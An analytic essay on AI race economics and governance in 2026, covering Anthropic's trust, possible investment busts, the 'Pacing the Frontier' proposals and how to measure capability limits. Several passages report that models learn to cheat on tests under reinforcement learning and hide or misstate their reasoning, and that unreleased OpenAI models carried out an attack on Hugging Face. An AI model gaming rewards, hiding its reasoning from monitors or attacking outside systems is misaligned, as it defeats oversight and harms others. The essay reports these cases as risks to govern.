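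Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's mission from shareholders. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, under which the five trustees would gain this power gradually.

Anthropic's early backers could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement with a large enough majority, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that this was still possible. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

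Outside investors seem to have less power since the listing, when the founders gained a narrow majority of the votes. The strategic business partners that invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

The Trust is less secure against insiders. Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule it if employees support them, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Most founders and employees are likely to own shares, and the founders sold some in the listing. A costly delay could reduce their wealth, so financial pressure on safety could come from inside Anthropic even if outside shareholders have little power.

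These checks did not prevent the change to the pause promise. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Semafor quotes a board member who favoured a more flexible system over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Although the Trust can protect the company from investors, directors who put the mission first could still reasonably have supported the change if they believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe.

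OpenAI's current structure rests on an agreement it made with state attorneys general in October 2025. An expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change that agreement because the structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Such a request would be much more direct evidence of investor pressure than anything at Anthropic so far, but it is only a prediction.

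### What do employees fear?

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

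These fears are mostly about decisions executives have not yet made. When the report came out, both companies were still withholding the models in question from the public. Mills's sources were anonymous, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a journalist, so we can't tell how common their views are.

Insiders describe a largely technical problem. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Some of the most advanced models also hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Some insiders believe researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

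OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but also warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face attack, which supports that warning.

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Coxon as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly".

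Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger thinks that Anthropic is trying its best and that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon puts more of the blame on competition, while Hubinger puts more on technical difficulty.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But the company also argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

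If competition is what stops AI companies from being more careful, they should welcome rules that bind their competitors too. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a critic of the industry, points out that OpenAI has tried in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI may have had good objections to the details, but its opposition makes competition a less convincing excuse.

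## What would a fall in AI investment or an agreed slowdown do to the race?

A fall in AI investment would probably slow the race, but it could also push the weakest companies to take larger risks. An agreed slowdown looks safer, because companies would still have money for safety work and could choose what to delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the idea in principle, but as of early December 2026 they had not settled where to set a limit, how to measure progress towards it or who would check.

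### Which money would stop first?

The Bank of England has warned of a "sudden correction" in technology shares, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* A correction need not hit every company at once. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that investors' bets on AI can't all pay off. If either the developers of large models or the companies that build applications on those models keep most of the revenue, the other group will suffer.

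If investors lost confidence more widely, the companies with the weakest finances would probably lose funding first, as happened in telecoms. In AI, these are start-ups with little revenue and developers of speculative data centres. Suppliers such as Nvidia might then stop buying shares in their customers, because their own sales would be falling.

Hyperscalers could keep spending the longest. Four of them had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the past year, so they could repeat that year's spending without borrowing, though this would leave little for shareholders. They probably couldn't spend a trillion dollars in 2027 without borrowing.

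Anthropic could survive a long freeze in funding but not a large fall in revenue. Its computing commitments until the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $288 billion over that time. Its cash of about $249 billion would cover the gap and leave roughly $20 billion a year for staff and everything else. If revenue fell by half, Anthropic would be about $58 billion short even if it paid nobody. (Some of the commitments depend on conditions or allow cancellation, so the real position is somewhat better.)

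OpenAI looks more exposed. By Pejic's figures, it had costs of about $24 billion in the third quarter and revenue of $10 billion. Once its cash ran out, it would have to cut costs by nearly 60% or find more revenue. The cut would be smaller if some of those costs, such as shares for employees, aren't paid in cash.

### Who would buy the chips and data centres?

In a bust, the most likely buyers would be hyperscalers, since they would still have profits. They are also among the few tenants large enough to take over a huge data centre from a failed developer. Lenders would own some sites but would need someone to run them. Computing power could therefore move from newer companies to established ones.

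A crash could help smaller developers by lowering the rent on chips. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour, of which $2 recovers the purchase price and $1 pays for electricity and upkeep. If demand falls, the owner is better off accepting any rent above $1 than leaving the chip idle, because the purchase price is already spent. A developer with $300 million could then rent up to 300 million hours instead of 100 million.

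Amodei's rule is that each tenfold increase in research spending brings a similar improvement, so three times as much computing would bring about 48% of that improvement. This would help newcomers follow the leaders more than overtake them. Safety researchers at universities and charities would also get cheaper computing. These savings would last only a few years because chips become obsolete so quickly.

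### Would the race slow down?

The race might not slow at first, because chips companies had already ordered would keep arriving. In the earlier example based on Amodei's figures, weak customer demand left a company with 50% more computing power for research. A developer with plenty of cash might therefore train larger models in the first year of a bust. Its research would slow later, when it ordered fewer chips.

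Some developers would probably fail or merge. In the simplified example based on *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, going from five rich firms to two poor ones lowers the chance of disaster only from 28% to 24%, but lengthens the average wait for AGI from 0.7 years to 21. Poor firms in that example are ten times slower than rich ones, and a bust would probably slow firms much less than that. Still, the example suggests that the main benefit would be extra time, and that this would help only if somebody used it for safety research.

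Polborn's model gives less comfort. In its numerical example, going from five players to two raises the chance of disaster from 4.5% to 6.7%.

### Would governments rescue AI companies?

One reason for the US government to step in would be the size of the losses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI. If those shares lost half their value and all others held steady, the whole market would fall by about 20%.

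Rivalry with China could also lead the US government to support AI companies if investment fell. It could buy shares, guarantee loans or become a large customer. The ORF Middle East commentary has already used this rivalry to argue for keeping an AI bubble going. The government let WorldCom go bankrupt in 2002, but few people thought the company's survival would decide a contest between countries.

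A government rescue that kept every competitor in business would prolong the race and might increase the political pressure to win it. However, the government could demand safety measures in return for its money, and companies would find it hard to refuse.

The expectation of a government rescue could make the boom larger. Suppose a lender thinks a borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting, and that it would lose half its money in a default. Its expected loss is 10% of the loan. If it thinks the government would cover its losses in half of such defaults, the expected loss falls to 5%, and it can lend at a lower interest rate.

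### Would a bust make AI safer?

For companies with enough cash, a bust should reduce the pressure to release models early. A developer would lose less in sales by testing for an extra month, just as delay costs the metal mines less when demand is weaker.

But cash also matters. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at firms that lost cash, and a developer that needs to cut costs may start with safety researchers whose work won't bring in revenue soon.

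Companies close to bankruptcy pose the greatest danger. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion. If it tests its new model carefully, the company will be worth $80 billion, and the lenders will take all of it. If it releases the model immediately, the company has a 20% chance of being worth $200 billion and an 80% chance of being worth $30 billion. The early release lowers the company's average value to $64 billion but raises the owners' average payoff from nothing to $20 billion, because the lenders bear the loss if the release fails. It also puts everyone else's safety at risk.

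Charities that fund independent safety research could lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that has a head of AI resilience and holds a large stake in OpenAI. If a foundation holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% a year, a 70% fall in the shares would cut its annual giving from $500 million to $150 million. A foundation that had already sold its shares would avoid this loss.

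### Could campaigners use a crash?

Some people who want stricter rules see a crash as an opportunity. The forum post *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that AI companies would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and public anger would make restrictions possible. A commenter in another forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, suggests using a lull in industry lobbying to bring in international treaties and controls on large models.

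AI companies would probably have less political influence after a crash, but angry politicians tend to regulate the harm they have just seen. After WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, while the telecom regulator became more willing to accept mergers. An AI crash might similarly bring stricter financial rules, and voters who had watched AI companies fail might find it harder to believe that AI was dangerous.

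The forum post also assumes that a crash would happen because models proved less useful than expected. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) similarly argued that marketing had vastly overstated what AI could do. That explanation is much less plausible after a year in which Anthropic's revenue grew several times over and models wrote most of the company's code. A crash now would more likely come from building too much or charging too little, and would leave very capable models in use.

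A crash would also hurt many people who never invested in AI. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* reports that Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School warns of a crash like those of the early 2000s or 2008 and recommends policies to prevent it. Hoping for a crash is therefore a poor safety strategy, though it makes sense to prepare for one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

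More than 1,200 people signed the open letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. SpaceX, which also develops AI, was missing.

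Critics attacked the statement from both sides. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was too soft. He said the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large.

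Sinofsky has a point, since OpenAI did pause some of its work on its own that summer. But a company that pauses for long can lose customers without making its competitors any safer.

The proposals became more specific in the autumn. In a post quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer understood its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

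1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023.

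The White House preferred a lighter approach. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, while Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

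In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### How would anyone measure a limit?

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

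OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own scores. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p* each time, then:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

A model that gives two correct pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is the loss, which developers reduce during pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

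Comparing companies' models is difficult because they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a document the same probability, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 500. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 16. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but companies would also need to test their models on the same text.

A more serious drawback is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in OpenAI's scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. (Changes in how OpenAI divided the text may have distorted the comparison.)

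Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could make the limit counterproductive, since insiders at both companies blame reinforcement learning for teaching models to cheat and to hide their cheating.

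A workable limit would probably need several measures, including tests of whether models can do AI research. Perplexity could still be one of them.

### Why slowing down is expensive

High share prices raise the cost of delay. If investors want a 12% annual return, pushing all of a company's future profits back by a year makes them worth about 11% less today. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of about $160 billion.

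If the company slowed down alone and lost a third of its future business to competitors, its total loss would be about $607 billion. An agreement that bound all its competitors would prevent almost three-quarters of that loss, leaving $160 billion.

An agreement between developers to slow down wouldn't reduce their computing bills. Anthropic's commitments average about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030, and its suppliers would still expect payment. But developers could still sell their existing models during a slowdown. In Amodei's example, each dollar of computing for customers brings in three dollars of revenue, so a developer that moved another $10 billion of computing from research to customers could earn up to $30 billion more. This is realistic while demand exceeds supply, although prices would fall if every developer did it.

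Investors in AI developers might gain from an agreement. In the basic contest, if all five firms cut their spending by 90%, their expected profit more than quadruples. Chip makers would lose because their sales would collapse. An agreement that slowed only the most dangerous research would cut spending much less, but suppliers would still have good reason to oppose it.

### Mergers, limits, inspection and liability

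The models of racing suggest several ways to change companies' incentives:

| Lever | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers | In the basic contest, going from five firms to three cuts total spending from 80% to 67% of the prize | In Polborn's model, fewer players are more dangerous; customers may pay more |
| Limits on computing power | In Gan's scenario, a common limit stretches the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69 | Better methods get more from the same chips |
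| Verified stopping | Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stop if they quickly see their rivals stop | A modest improvement in monitoring can backfire when firms distrust each other |
| Liability for large harms | In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm makes the right choice if it bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit | No company could pay for a global disaster |

Mergers are the easiest to arrange, and a bust would cause some anyway. But a merged company can pool its chips and researchers, so it may move faster than either did alone.

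Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is, but a fixed limit on chips would weaken as methods improved. If methods improved enough each year to triple what a chip could do, a company with the same number of chips could do nine times as much after two years.

Verified stopping most directly addresses the fear that a competitor is secretly continuing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice a forbidden training run within days, the kind of fast detection that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need. This arrangement would work only if evaluators could report what they found without the company's permission.

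Liability would be least useful in a bust, because a company whose value fell from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion could pay only a fifth as much for the harm it caused.

These levers can support each other. Limits on computing power could buy time, and inspectors could check that companies respected them.

### Who gains, and who stays outside?

Competing companies that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, expects a slowdown to raise antitrust problems. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, also names antitrust as a main obstacle. It describes four versions of a pause: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor whose findings would make every member pause, and a legal requirement. The legal requirement should carry the least antitrust risk, because companies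 would be following the law and not an agreement with each other.

Even a lawful slowdown would reduce competition to build better models, and patients, scientists and other users would wait longer for the benefits. Governments could limit these effects by restricting only dangerous capabilities and leaving companies free to compete on everything else, including price.

Rules can also protect established companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million of revenue would spend half. Exempting companies whose models fall well below the frontier would solve most of this problem.

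Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company winning the race shouldn't decide how fast everyone goes. Amodei published the September plan while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown could help preserve Anthropic's lead. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limits.

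Developers outside the agreement are the hardest problem. Suppose its members are six months ahead of everyone else and halve their speed. An outsider at full speed catches up after a year, by which time the members have made only six months of progress, so they have delayed the frontier by six months. A complete halt would delay it by the same amount. In general, members can delay progress by no more than the length of their lead before an outsider overtakes them. In this example, that is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

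Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. This would not cover China at first, but it would give the United States tested rules and inspectors to offer in negotiations.

The six-month limit is too pessimistic if outsiders make progress partly by copying the leaders, because the outsiders would slow down as they caught up. Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.
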